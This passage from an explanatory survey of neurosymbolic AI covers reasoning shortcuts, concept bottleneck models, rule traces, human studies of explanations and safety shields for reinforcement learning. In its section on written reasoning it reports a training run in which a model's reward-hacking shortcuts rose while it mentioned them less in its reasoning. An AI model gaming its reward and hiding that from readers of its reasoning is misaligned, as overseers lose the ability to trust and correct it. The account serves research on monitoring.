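Suppose the dashcam network reports a red light when it sees either a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian. The stop rule treats the two alike, so the car always does the right thing. Marconato and colleagues consider what happens if the same network goes into an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians:

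| In the image | Network reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule | Right action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red light only | red light | stop | go | go |
| pedestrian only | red light | stop | go | stop |
| both | red light | stop | go | stop |
| neither | nothing | go | go | go |

The new rule is correct, but the network still makes a mistake that was harmless before, and that mistake now makes the ambulance drive on with a pedestrian in the road.

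To define this formally, let g be the true concept values in an image, α(g) the values that the network reports, and β the rule that turns concept values into an answer. The network has a reasoning shortcut if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, but α(g) ≠ g for at least one g.

More images would not solve the problem. Three of the four possible states of the road lead to "stop", and the network can report each of them as any of the three. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 groundings that fit the data perfectly, only one of which is right. In general, each answer that follows from M combinations of concepts multiplies the number of such groundings by M to the power of M, which is ten billion for M = 10.

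Marconato and colleagues stress that a shortcut is harmless if people only want correct answers that obey the rules on the original task. It causes problems when someone reuses the concepts, reads them as an explanation, or tries to prove that the car always stops for pedestrians.

### Counting the assignments that fit

Suppose a digit-addition system is trained on only two sums, 0 + 6 = 6 and 2 + 8 = 10, with each digit on the left shown as a handwritten image. One network reads each image separately, so it has to assign a value from 0 to 9 to each of the four handwritten symbols. Seven pairs of digits add up to 6, from 0 + 6 to 6 + 0, and nine add up to 10, from 1 + 9 to 9 + 1. The two sums have no symbol in common, so 7 × 9 = 63 assignments fit the training data.

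Now add a third sum, 0 + 2 = 2. The network could read the symbol 0 as 0, 1 or 2:

| Reads 0 as | Then reads 2 as | Then reads 6 as | Then reads 8 as | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | yes, and correct |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 | yes, but wrong |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 10 | no, 10 is not a digit |

Two assignments are left. A fourth sum, 0 + 0 = 0, forces the network to read 0 correctly, which rules out the wrong assignment.

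Marconato and colleagues give a general formula for the number of shortcuts:

Σ 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1, summed over every α that the network can learn.

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the final −1 removes the correct grounding. The formula covers groundings that always assign the same values to the same true concepts. Four factors determine the result.

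If the answer is 2a + b for two true-or-false concepts a and b, each of the four combinations gives a different answer, so there are no shortcuts. The stop rule has 26 shortcuts because three of the four combinations give the same answer.

**The coverage of the data.** Each new sum in the example removed wrong assignments, although the rule of addition stayed the same.

**The class of networks.** The example assumed that the network processes each image separately. A network that processes both images together could read the same symbol differently in different pairs. It would have seven options for 0 + 6, nine for 2 + 8, three for 0 + 2 and one for 0 + 0, so 189 groundings would fit all four sums. Separate processing is therefore a strong restriction. With it, each double in the data, such as 3 + 3 = 6, fixes its own digit, so full digit addition has no shortcuts. Separate processing doesn't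 always rule out shortcuts, though. If the task is to tell whether two binary digits differ, the network can still swap 0 and 1 everywhere.

An extra training loss can rule out some wrong groundings that still fit the answers. A reconstruction loss, for example, trains a second network to redraw each image from its concept value. In the table above, the wrong assignment reads both 0 and 2 as 1, so the second network could not redraw both symbols correctly from that value. But with only the first two sums, 32 of the 63 assignments give each symbol a different value. One of those 32 is correct, so reconstruction would leave 31 shortcuts.

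### Shortcuts in benchmark tests

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* introduced rsbench, a set of arithmetic, visual logic and driving tasks that allow shortcuts. It concluded that getting neurosymbolic systems or ordinary networks to learn good concepts is far from solved.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested three of the methods described earlier on rsbench tasks, without concept labels:

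| Concept accuracy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd (adding handwritten digits) | 8% | 8% | 13% |
| Kand-Logic (patterns of shapes and colours) | 39% | 35% | 36% |

Random guessing would score about 10% on the digits and 33% on the shapes and colours, so the networks had learned almost nothing about what the concepts mean. On the BDD-OIA driving data, DeepProbLog's concept F1 was only 0.08.

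MNIST-EvenOdd shows how far the accuracy of answers and concepts can diverge. It has four sums of even digits (0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8) and four of odd digits (1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9). A network can get all eight right with only three values:

- It reads 0 and 5 as 2.
- It reads 1, 2, 6 and 7 as 4.
- It reads 3, 4, 8 and 9 as 6.

For example, 3 + 9 becomes 6 + 6 = 12, so every answer is correct even though every digit is wrong. The trained networks probably learned something similar. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also measured concept collapse, the share of concept values that a network never uses. It was between 67% and 79% for these three methods, so the networks used only two or three of the ten digits.

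Shortcuts may not explain all of the Kand-Logic result. Improving the concepts there also made the final answers considerably more accurate, so the original networks had not fully learned the task.

A network that has learned a shortcut can still get the final answers right, so the best check is to compare its concepts with human labels on some test images. Without labels, engineers can train several networks and see whether their concepts agree. Disagreement is a clear warning, but agreement proves little, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

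### Checking the rules before training

Engineers can also look for shortcuts before they train anything. In 2026, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treated the question as a constraint problem. Their program takes the rules, the intended meaning of each network output, and a few training examples where the rules alone are not enough. A solver then searches for a second set of meanings that satisfies all the constraints. If none exists, the constraints fix the meanings. They ran the program on eight rsbench tasks, stopping each search at 10,000 results:

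| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts that use every meaning once |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kandinsky (simplified) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 |
| CLE4EVR (scenes of simple objects) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
| SDD-OIA (synthetic driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |

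The last four rows are based on only two to eight made-up examples per task, so the full datasets may allow fewer shortcuts.

The last column excludes groundings that merge two concepts, which leaves one shortcut in MNIST-EvenOdd. This shortcut swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9, so every even digit is read as odd and every odd digit as even. A model that learned it would get every digit wrong but have zero concept collapse.

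A quicker test is to swap two meanings and check whether the rules still hold. If they do, there is a shortcut. But a shortcut can exist even when every such swap breaks the rules, as Takemura and colleagues show with an example adapted here to traffic signals. Suppose the only rules are that green follows red, amber follows green and red follows amber. Swapping any two meanings reverses the order and breaks the rules. Yet a network could read red as green, green as amber and amber as red, and the order would still be correct.

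When the constraints allow several assignments of meanings to symbols, a few labels may be enough to identify the right one. Each label has at most r possible values, so choosing among N assignments takes at least log N / log r labels. For the 63 assignments in the addition example, this gives 1.8, so at least two labels are needed. Two are enough, because labelling the symbols 0 and 2 also determines 6 and 8. But on the BDD-OIA driving data, when Takemura and colleagues fixed meanings one at a time until no shortcut was left, they had to fix all 21.

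The check may also be slow on large problems. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The rsbench tool countrss estimates the number of shortcuts instead of listing them, but it assumes that the network processes each object separately.

### Why networks are confident in wrong concepts

Ideally, a network that cannot distinguish which of two concepts is present would assign probability to both. Most systems make this difficult by treating concepts as independent given the image, which speeds up the probability calculation.

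Suppose an image labelled "stop" shows a pedestrian, and the network's training gives it no way to tell pedestrians from red lights. It should give a 50% chance to "red light only" and 50% to "pedestrian only". Both mean "stop", so the probability of stopping would be 1. But if the two outputs are independent, setting each to 0.5 also gives a 25% chance to "neither", which lowers the probability of stopping to 0.75. That probability can reach 1 only if at least one output is 1, so training pushes the network to become certain of a concept, even if it is the wrong one. Marconato and colleagues report a proof by van Krieken and colleagues (2025) that the independence assumption prevents networks from expressing this kind of uncertainty for most rules.

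One way around this, called bears, trains several concept networks, typically five to ten. Each must give correct answers, but an extra loss term pushes them to use different concepts. In the dashcam example, one network might label every pedestrian a red light while another labels every red light a pedestrian. Averaging their predictions gives low confidence in both concepts but still gives full confidence in stopping. Confidence also stays high for green lights if all the networks recognise them correctly.

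A newer method, NeSyDM, needs only one network. It starts with every concept hidden and fills them in over several steps, so later values can depend on earlier ones. In tests, including on unfamiliar data, its confidence matched its accuracy at least as well as bears' did.

Neither method removes the shortcut, but both show people which concepts not to trust. They can also reduce the amount of labelling needed, because annotators can start with the concepts whose predictions are most uncertain.

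### What the remedies cost and guarantee

| Remedy | Extra cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | annotation, often a lot | removes all shortcuts if the labels cover enough combinations |
| Several tasks at once | answers for each extra task | can remove shortcuts, depending on the tasks |
| Prototypes | a few labelled examples per concept | as good as full labels if concepts form separate clusters |
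| Reconstruction | a second network | prevents merged concepts, but not swapped ones |
| Entropy term | very little | none |
| bears or NeSyDM | more computation | does not remove shortcuts, but signals doubt |

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but a flexible network can fit every labelled combination of concepts and still get unlabelled combinations wrong. In the worst case, annotators would have to label every combination.

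Training on several tasks works by adding constraints. In the addition example with 63 assignments, if the labels also give the product of each pair, only four assignments fit, because the sum and product determine which two digits are present but not their order. If the labels instead show which digit is larger, 12 assignments fit. With all three labels, only the correct assignment fits. Marconato and colleagues say that sums and products alone are enough in a similar example, but the digits in each pair could still be swapped there.

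Sometimes adding a rule has no downside. If the dashcam system also has a rule that a signal can't be red and green at once, it can no longer label a pedestrian at a green light as a red light. But this only works if the training data includes such images, and some tasks have no sensible rule to add. Addition, for example, can't be made stricter without changing what it means.

Prototypes make better use of a few labels. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a concept's prototype is the average embedding of its labelled examples. The probability that a new image shows a concept is proportional to e^(−d²), where d is the distance between the image's embedding and the concept's prototype, so nearer concepts are more probable. If there are two concepts, at squared distances of 1 and 3, the nearer one has a probability of 0.88. Because these probabilities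 depend on the prototypes, the labelled examples influence how the network learns from every unlabelled image.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared this approach with other remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd:

| Concept F1 | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy term | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
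| Entropy term and those labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Pretraining on one labelled image per digit, plus altered copies | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Prototypes from one labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

In theory, labelling every 4 and 9 should have been enough to identify all ten digits. Knowing 4 determines 6 and 8, which determine 0 and 2, and knowing 9 determines the odd digits in the same way. The poor scores suggest that training got stuck before it reached the best solution, a problem the counting theory doesn't cover. The entropy term pushes the network to use all ten digits, and only two of the 36 assignments that fit use them all. This may explain why the entropy term worked so much better when combined with the labels.

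The fairest comparison for prototypes is with pretraining, since both used the same labelled images. Prototypes did much better on the digits but only slightly better on Kand-Logic, where DeepProbLog scored 0.94 with prototypes and 0.91 with pretraining. Prototypes also depend on an example of every concept. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia left out the examples for one Kand-Logic concept, DeepProbLog's score fell to 0.65, and it fell to 0.42 when they left out the examples for two.

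Real driving images remain difficult. With 126 images labelled for all 21 concepts, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 on BDD-OIA from 0.08 to 0.16, a gain smaller than the reported spread in the scores. Concept collapse fell more clearly, from 82% to 35%. According to Marconato and colleagues, no remedy tried on BDD-OIA removes all of the dataset's shortcuts.

### When the system also learns the rules

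The problem gets worse when the model must learn the rules too, as in a concept bottleneck model without concept labels. Bortolotti and colleagues call the resulting failures joint reasoning shortcuts, because the concepts, the rules or both may be wrong.

In one example, the system must tell whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, but never even-odd. The system could learn to read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, then subtract the second value from the first. This gives the correct answers for the three kinds of training pair, which are 0, 0 and 1. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1, which isn't a possible answer.

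Some differences from the intended concepts are harmless. If the system swaps the names of two digits and its learned rule makes up for the swap, people can swap the names back afterwards. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore don't count such cases as shortcuts. Renaming can't help in the subtraction example, because the system has merged all the odd digits and doesn't distinguish a 3 from a 7.

Even excluding the harmless cases, there are far more possible shortcuts when the system learns the rules. For the odd-or-even task with digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the system learns it. The usual remedies also help less. Concept labels can make the concepts accurate, but the system may still learn a rule that fails on new combinations.

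### Correct symbols and multi-step reasoning

If the concepts are correct and an exact program applies the rules, the answer follows automatically. This is not true when the reasoning is also learned. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, tested two versions of Logic Tensor Networks on images of Sudoku-like puzzles. One went from the image to the finished solution in a single step. The other refined its solution over many steps, and its training loss measured the errors at every step. Both read about 95% of the training digits correctly, but they differed greatly on new kinds of puzzle:

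| Puzzles solved | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Digits that were not in the training puzzles | 8% | 62% |
| New arithmetic rules | 22% | 52% |
| Hard puzzles that need longer chains of reasoning | 4% | 36% |

Shahid and Rothe conclude that reasoning needs its own training objective and doesn't emerge from good grounding. The results support this for learned reasoning, but the two versions differed in both design and training, so it is unclear which difference mattered more. A third version reasoned in many steps but received the correct symbols directly. It solved about eight fewer puzzles out of 50 than the version that read the images. Shahid and Rothe suggest that practising on uncertain symbols makes the reasoning more robust, but they did not test this explanation separately.

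The experiment did not include an exact solver, which could handle a long chain of reasoning without training but would be more sensitive to misread digits. If a puzzle has 20 clues and the network reads each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it reads all 20 correctly only 36% of the time.

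## Can a hybrid system explain its decisions?

A hybrid system that applies its rules at run time can print a record of how it reached a decision, which researchers call a trace. For the dashcam image with outputs of 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", the trace could look like this:

```
Decision: stop (probability 0.92)
Rule 1: stop if there is a red light      red light:  0.90
Rule 2: stop if there is a pedestrian     pedestrian: 0.20
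```

This is a faithful explanation of the symbolic step, because the system computed 0.92 from exactly these rules and numbers. Anyone can test it by changing a value. Setting "red light" to 0 lowers the probability of stopping to 0.2, while setting "pedestrian" to 0 lowers it only to 0.9, so the red light mattered far more.

The trace doesn't show how the network arrived at 0.9. The network may have responded to the traffic light, the brake lights of the car in front or a queue of stopped cars, and the trace would be the same in each case. Marra and colleagues make this point about neurosymbolic models in general. If the network has learned a wrong grounding, the trace may even list a red light when the image shows only a pedestrian.

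A trace that leaves out the probabilities can be misleading. In the earlier case where both outputs were 0.4, the probability of stopping was 0.64, but the most likely state of the road was "no red light and no pedestrian", with a probability of 0.36. A trace that listed only the most likely concepts would read "no red light, no pedestrian, therefore stop".

Lending shows a similar limit. US law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) point out in *Symbols and Neurons* that rules translate easily into such reasons. They also describe a bank that forbids the use of postcodes to avoid discriminating between neighbourhoods. A model can often reconstruct the postcode from property values and the types of local business. A trace would correctly show that no rule used the postcode, even though the decision depended on where the applicant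 lived.

### Rules that leave no trace

A network trained with a rule as a penalty does not contain an explicit rule that can be inspected afterwards. In the earlier semantic loss example, the network computes its three outputs in parallel from the image, so setting "red light" to 0 by hand leaves "stop" at 0.6. An engineer can check whether the outputs agree with the rule, but Stan and colleagues note that this only certifies compliance and does not show what caused the output. Marra and colleagues count access to the reasoning at run time as an advantage of keeping rules explicit.

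Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that a system needs several readable points in its computation, and that changing the value at any of them must change what follows. A concept bottleneck has only one such point. NLProlog, which builds proofs about text, has one at every proof step, although a neural network still determines whether two phrases mean the same thing within each step. Yang gives the example of a customer-service agent that must pass a refund amount through a readable checkpoint, where a person can correct it before the refund is issued. Yang reports no experiments and acknowledges that most existing systems of this kind use small networks and handle one narrow task.

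### MYCIN and the problem of long traces

Explanations of this kind are much older than modern neural networks. MYCIN, a program Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. A doctor typed in answers to its questions about the patient. Typing WHY displayed the rule that prompted a question, and typing HOW displayed the rules behind a conclusion. Because the doctor supplied the findings, the trace covered every step from the findings to the recommendation, whereas the dashcam trace covers only the steps after the network.

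MYCIN's traces still left out the reasons for the rules. In 1983, William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, gave the example of a rule that excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The trace could show that the rule had fired, but not that the drug can permanently stain growing teeth. A doctor needs that reason to judge when an exception is worth making.

Traces also become less useful as they grow. Stan and colleagues cite a 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, and suggest that even a decision tree ten levels deep may overwhelm a layperson. They recommend grouping related conditions into larger concepts and showing only the parts that matter to the user's question.

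But some decisions have no short explanation. Suppose a car must stop for any of 300 hazards, and the network gives each one an independent probability of 1%. The probability of stopping is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.95, even though each hazard is almost certainly absent. Removing any one of them lowers the result by only 0.0005. A full trace would have 300 nearly identical lines, and a list of the top three reasons would account for almost none of the decision.

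Machine-made proofs are an extreme case. Reading the 17 million lines of the first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take 197 days at one line per second without a break. Even the 76,000-line version would take 21 hours. People can trust the theorem without reading every line, but mathematicians would need a much shorter account, organised around the main ideas, to understand why it is true.

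Readable rules can also make people worse at a task. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) tested whether people learned simple games better with machine-produced rules. The rules did harm when they required searching through too many possibilities and offered no shortcuts. A follow-up, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), found that people understood more when they learned the concepts in order of increasing complexity. Both papers measured understanding by how well people handled new cases, which is a stricter test than asking whether an explanation seemed clear.

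### Do people make better decisions with explanations?

The largest test of concept displays is Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, with 705 participants. In one study, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, they decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items, and the researchers chose them so that the model was right on eight. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four levels of help:

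| Help from the model | Emails: correct | Sparrows: correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could edit | 83% | 83% |

The concepts did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy in either study, compared with seeing the answer alone. People and the model together were barely more accurate than the model's own 80%. Concepts did help with emails that the model got wrong. People who saw fixed concepts judged 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. There was no significant difference for sparrows that the model got wrong.

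Editing had mixed results. People tended to edit the right concepts. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the correct ones. But about a third of those who could edit never did. When these people were excluded, the editing group's accuracy rose to 86% for sparrows, significantly better than the answer alone. Those who edited may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. In both studies, people who edited rated the model lower on one of eight questions about trust, perhaps because they had seen its mistakes.

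In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested concept editing on 12 people with expertise in dermatology. Each examined ten images of skin conditions using a model that displayed 22 concepts and diagnosed 70% of the images correctly. Seven people made a total of 93 edits, and their average accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 78.0% for the five who made none. The edits usually made the concept values more accurate, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis, and its overall accuracy did not improve. These results are much less encouraging than those of Koh and colleagues, whose simulated corrections greatly reduced errors on knee X-rays. One likely reason is that the skin model weighted the concepts differently than the doctors would have.

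On images where the experts edited nothing, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. Furby and colleagues interpret this as over-trust, but the experts may have made no edits simply because the model was right.

The same team had 104 people play blackjack with advice from either an accurate model or a deliberately weakened one. Seeing concepts raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the weakened one. Letting people edit the concepts brought no significant further gain, although those who edited agreed with the model more often. Each group had only 13 people, so these results are much less certain than those of Bogani and colleagues.

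In experiments with 3,800 people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021, cited by Stan and colleagues) found that those who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The models were plain formulas for apartment prices, so even a complete and faithful explanation can distract people from an obvious error.

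Effort may explain some of these differences. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and Jörke, 2022), 731 people across five studies solved mazes with a simulated AI. How often they accepted wrong answers depended on how hard the maze and the explanation were, and on how much they were paid for a correct answer. People seem to check an explanation when checking is easier than solving the problem themselves. This fits Bogani and colleagues' advice to use concept displays for tasks that people find hard, with concepts that they can easily see.

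### Explainability that nobody measured

Most papers on explainable AI don't test their explanations with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability or interpretability for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Only 253 used terms that suggested human involvement in the evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, included a human study. A keyword search can miss some studies, but it would have to miss a great many to change the conclusion. Stan and colleagues also found few studies with people in their review of 273 papers on symbolic explanations for neural networks.

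Neurosymbolic research has the same gap. Mättas and colleagues recorded whether papers had measured a benefit, proved it formally or only claimed it. For understandability, 29 of the 83 ratings in their table are "claimed", compared with 5 of 140 for performance. A paper can appear more than once. Even a benefit rated "measured" may not have been tested with people, since researchers can also measure properties such as the length of a rule or how closely it matches a network's behaviour.

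### How written reasoning differs from a trace

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This can look like a trace and is often easier to read. Suppose a language model in a car writes "The light is red, so I must stop" and then outputs "stop". The output may depend on that sentence, but the model could also have selected "stop" for another reason and written the sentence anyway. Yang cites research showing that written reasoning does not always reflect the model's internal computation. In the rule layer, by contrast, "stop" depends on the red-light value by construction.

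Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task as intended, to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

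If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46. Someone reading only the reasoning could have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

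A language model can produce a real trace by writing a program for other software to run. The four-line bakery program faithfully records how the interpreter got 74, as long as the system returns that number unchanged. The program does not show why the model chose a plus sign for the returned loaves.

Ordinary code produces a rule layer's trace, so training cannot remove a rule from it. But training can change what the concept values mean. In the earlier example of leakage, an output of 0.3 for "red light" came to mean a fallen tree. The trace for that decision would read "red light: 0.3, above the threshold of 0.2, stop". The numbers would all be correct, but a reader would not learn that there was a tree in the road.

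## Is a hybrid system more reliable?

"Reliable" can mean that a system always obeys a specification, that it succeeds more often, or that it fails in ways people can foresee. A system may be reliable in one sense but not another. For example, a car that never leaves the garage always obeys the rule against running red lights but fails to transport anyone.

### How a shield works

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trying actions and gradually coming to prefer those that earn more reward. Some of the actions it tries may be dangerous, and even a fully trained agent may choose a dangerous one. A shield is a module that checks each proposed action against a specification and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to compute shields automatically.

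In one example, an agent controls a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. It opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. According to the specification, the tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The designers also supply a rough model of the tank, in which 1 to 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litres flow out per second whether it is open or closed. The model leaves out how energy use depends on the water level, which the agent has to learn.

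A program then builds the shield in four steps:

1. It combines the specification and the model into a game. Each second, the agent sets the valve and the environment chooses any flow that the model allows. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
2. It marks every state that violates the specification.
3. It also marks every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state, whatever the agent does. It repeats this step until it finds no more.
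4. In each remaining state, it allows only the actions that are certain to lead to another unmarked state.

The third step lets the shield account for future water levels. Once the valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds, and up to 6 litres may flow in while none flows out. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because from 94 the level could reach 100. Closing the valve could lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

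A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose any action and replace unsafe ones. Replacement works even with an agent that has finished training, and the agent doesn't need any information about the shield. However, an agent trained with replacement may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields on a simulated car that learned to drive around a block. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations without changing the agent's performance.

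### What the guarantee depends on

The shield comes with a proof that the agent will never violate the specification, and that the shield blocks no more actions than the model requires. But the proof assumes that the shield's inputs, the model and the specification are all correct. An error in any of them can make the tank overflow:

| Source of the error | Example | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
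| Perception | the gauge shows 93 litres when the tank holds 96 | the shield allows the valve to open, and the level reaches 102 |
| Model | the pipe delivers 3 litres per second, not 2 | the valve opens at 93 litres, and the level reaches 102 |
| Specification | the designers enter the capacity as 110 litres | the shield allows levels of up to 109 |

A running system can detect some model errors. If the water rises by 3 litres in one second, which the model rules out, the system could raise an alarm. A faulty gauge is harder to notice, because 93 litres is a normal reading.

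The 2017 experiments avoided the perception problem. In Seaquest, the agent received only the screen image, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen supply directly from the simulator. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review, notes that a shield can keep an agent out of any state marked "collision" but, like the dashcam stop rule, cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

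The model can also be hard to obtain. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates one automatically from a simulated grid world, then computes the shield and hides unsafe actions from the agent. It can generate the model because the simulator's code defines everything that can happen, but no such code exists for a real street.

Specifications can contain the same translation errors as other formalisations, and they can also be too strict. The review describes a simulated delivery drone that the wind sometimes pushed off course. A shield that allowed no risk of a crash sent the drone on a long detour around a building. Shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5% let it fly between buildings, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with the strict shield or no shield.

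### Shields for uncertain environments

A shield that allows some risk usually limits the probability of an accident within a fixed number of steps. This limit is hard to enforce because small risks add up. Suppose the limit is 10% over four steps, and a shortcut carries a 6% risk each time. A simple shield allows the shortcut because the agent could avoid all risk afterwards. But it repeats this check at every step, so the agent may take the shortcut four times, with a total risk of 1 − 0.94⁴, or 22%.

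*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a risk budget. If the agent starts with a budget of 10% and takes the shortcut safely, the remaining budget v must satisfy 0.06 + 0.94v ≤ 0.10, so v is at most 4.3%. That is too little to take the shortcut again with certainty, but the agent may still take it with a probability of up to 71%.

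Their shield also works when nobody knows the environment's probabilities in advance. It uses samples to estimate a range for each probability, then assumes the worst value in that range. For example, if an action causes no accidents in 10 tries, the simplest estimate of its risk is zero, but a standard 95% confidence interval extends to 31%. After 1,000 tries without an accident, the upper limit falls to 0.4%.

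The team compared this cautious shield with one that used simple estimates, testing both in two versions of each of three simulated environments. With small and moderate numbers of samples, the simple shield often missed the required level of safety, while the cautious one met it. However, the agent earned less reward with the cautious shield at first, and with very few samples the shield sometimes could not be built because no behaviour was provably safe enough. As the number of samples grew, its results approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence, and the method needs a simulator in which the agent can try every action many times.

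### Shields for unreliable perception

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) deals with errors in perception. In one test, a simulated aircraft uses a camera to stay near the centre line while taxiing. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading, and is often wrong. Scarbro and Mangal use labelled images to estimate how often it mistakes each position for another.

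Their simpler shield keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible position, and updates it after every action and observation. A more cautious version keeps a whole range of beliefs, because the network's error rates are themselves uncertain. It allows an action only if the action is likely enough to be safe under every belief in that range. Each figure below comes from 200 simulated runs of up to 20 steps, using the setting that gave that shield the fewest failures:

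| What the shield uses | Failed | Got stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| One belief based on the full history | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| A range of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

"Stuck" means that the shield blocked every action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) notes that this can happen even with perfect perception. An older type of shield, which is based only on which positions are possible and not on how probable they are, blocked almost every run from the start.

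The failures in the table come from perception errors. In this simulation, the underlying shield allows only actions that keep the aircraft safe given its true position, so an aircraft that always knew its position would not have failed. Even the best of these shields failed in about a quarter of the runs.

The formal guarantee is also weak over long periods. Suppose each allowed action has a probability of at least β of being one that the underlying shield would permit, and such an action keeps the system safe with probability at least γ. The probability of staying safe for H steps is then at least (βγ)ᴴ. With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and 20 steps, this lower bound is 36%, though the true probability may be much higher. The guarantee no longer holds if the network's error rates in use fall outside the estimated ranges, as they might in weather that the labelled images did not include.

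The computation required is another limit. The cautious shield was practical for problems with 16 and 50 states, but not for those with 82 and 344. Shields for fully observed environments can handle billions of states, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

A system that gets stuck needs a fallback. A car can often brake, and a drone may be able to land. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a decision module switches to a simpler, verified controller when the system gets close to its safety limits.

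### The Tufts robot comparison

A system that is guaranteed to be safe may still fail often at its task. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang et al., 2026), a study led from Tufts University, compared a hybrid robot controller with an end-to-end one on a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A simulated robot arm had to move a stack of blocks from one platform to another, one block at a time, without ever putting a larger block on a smaller one.

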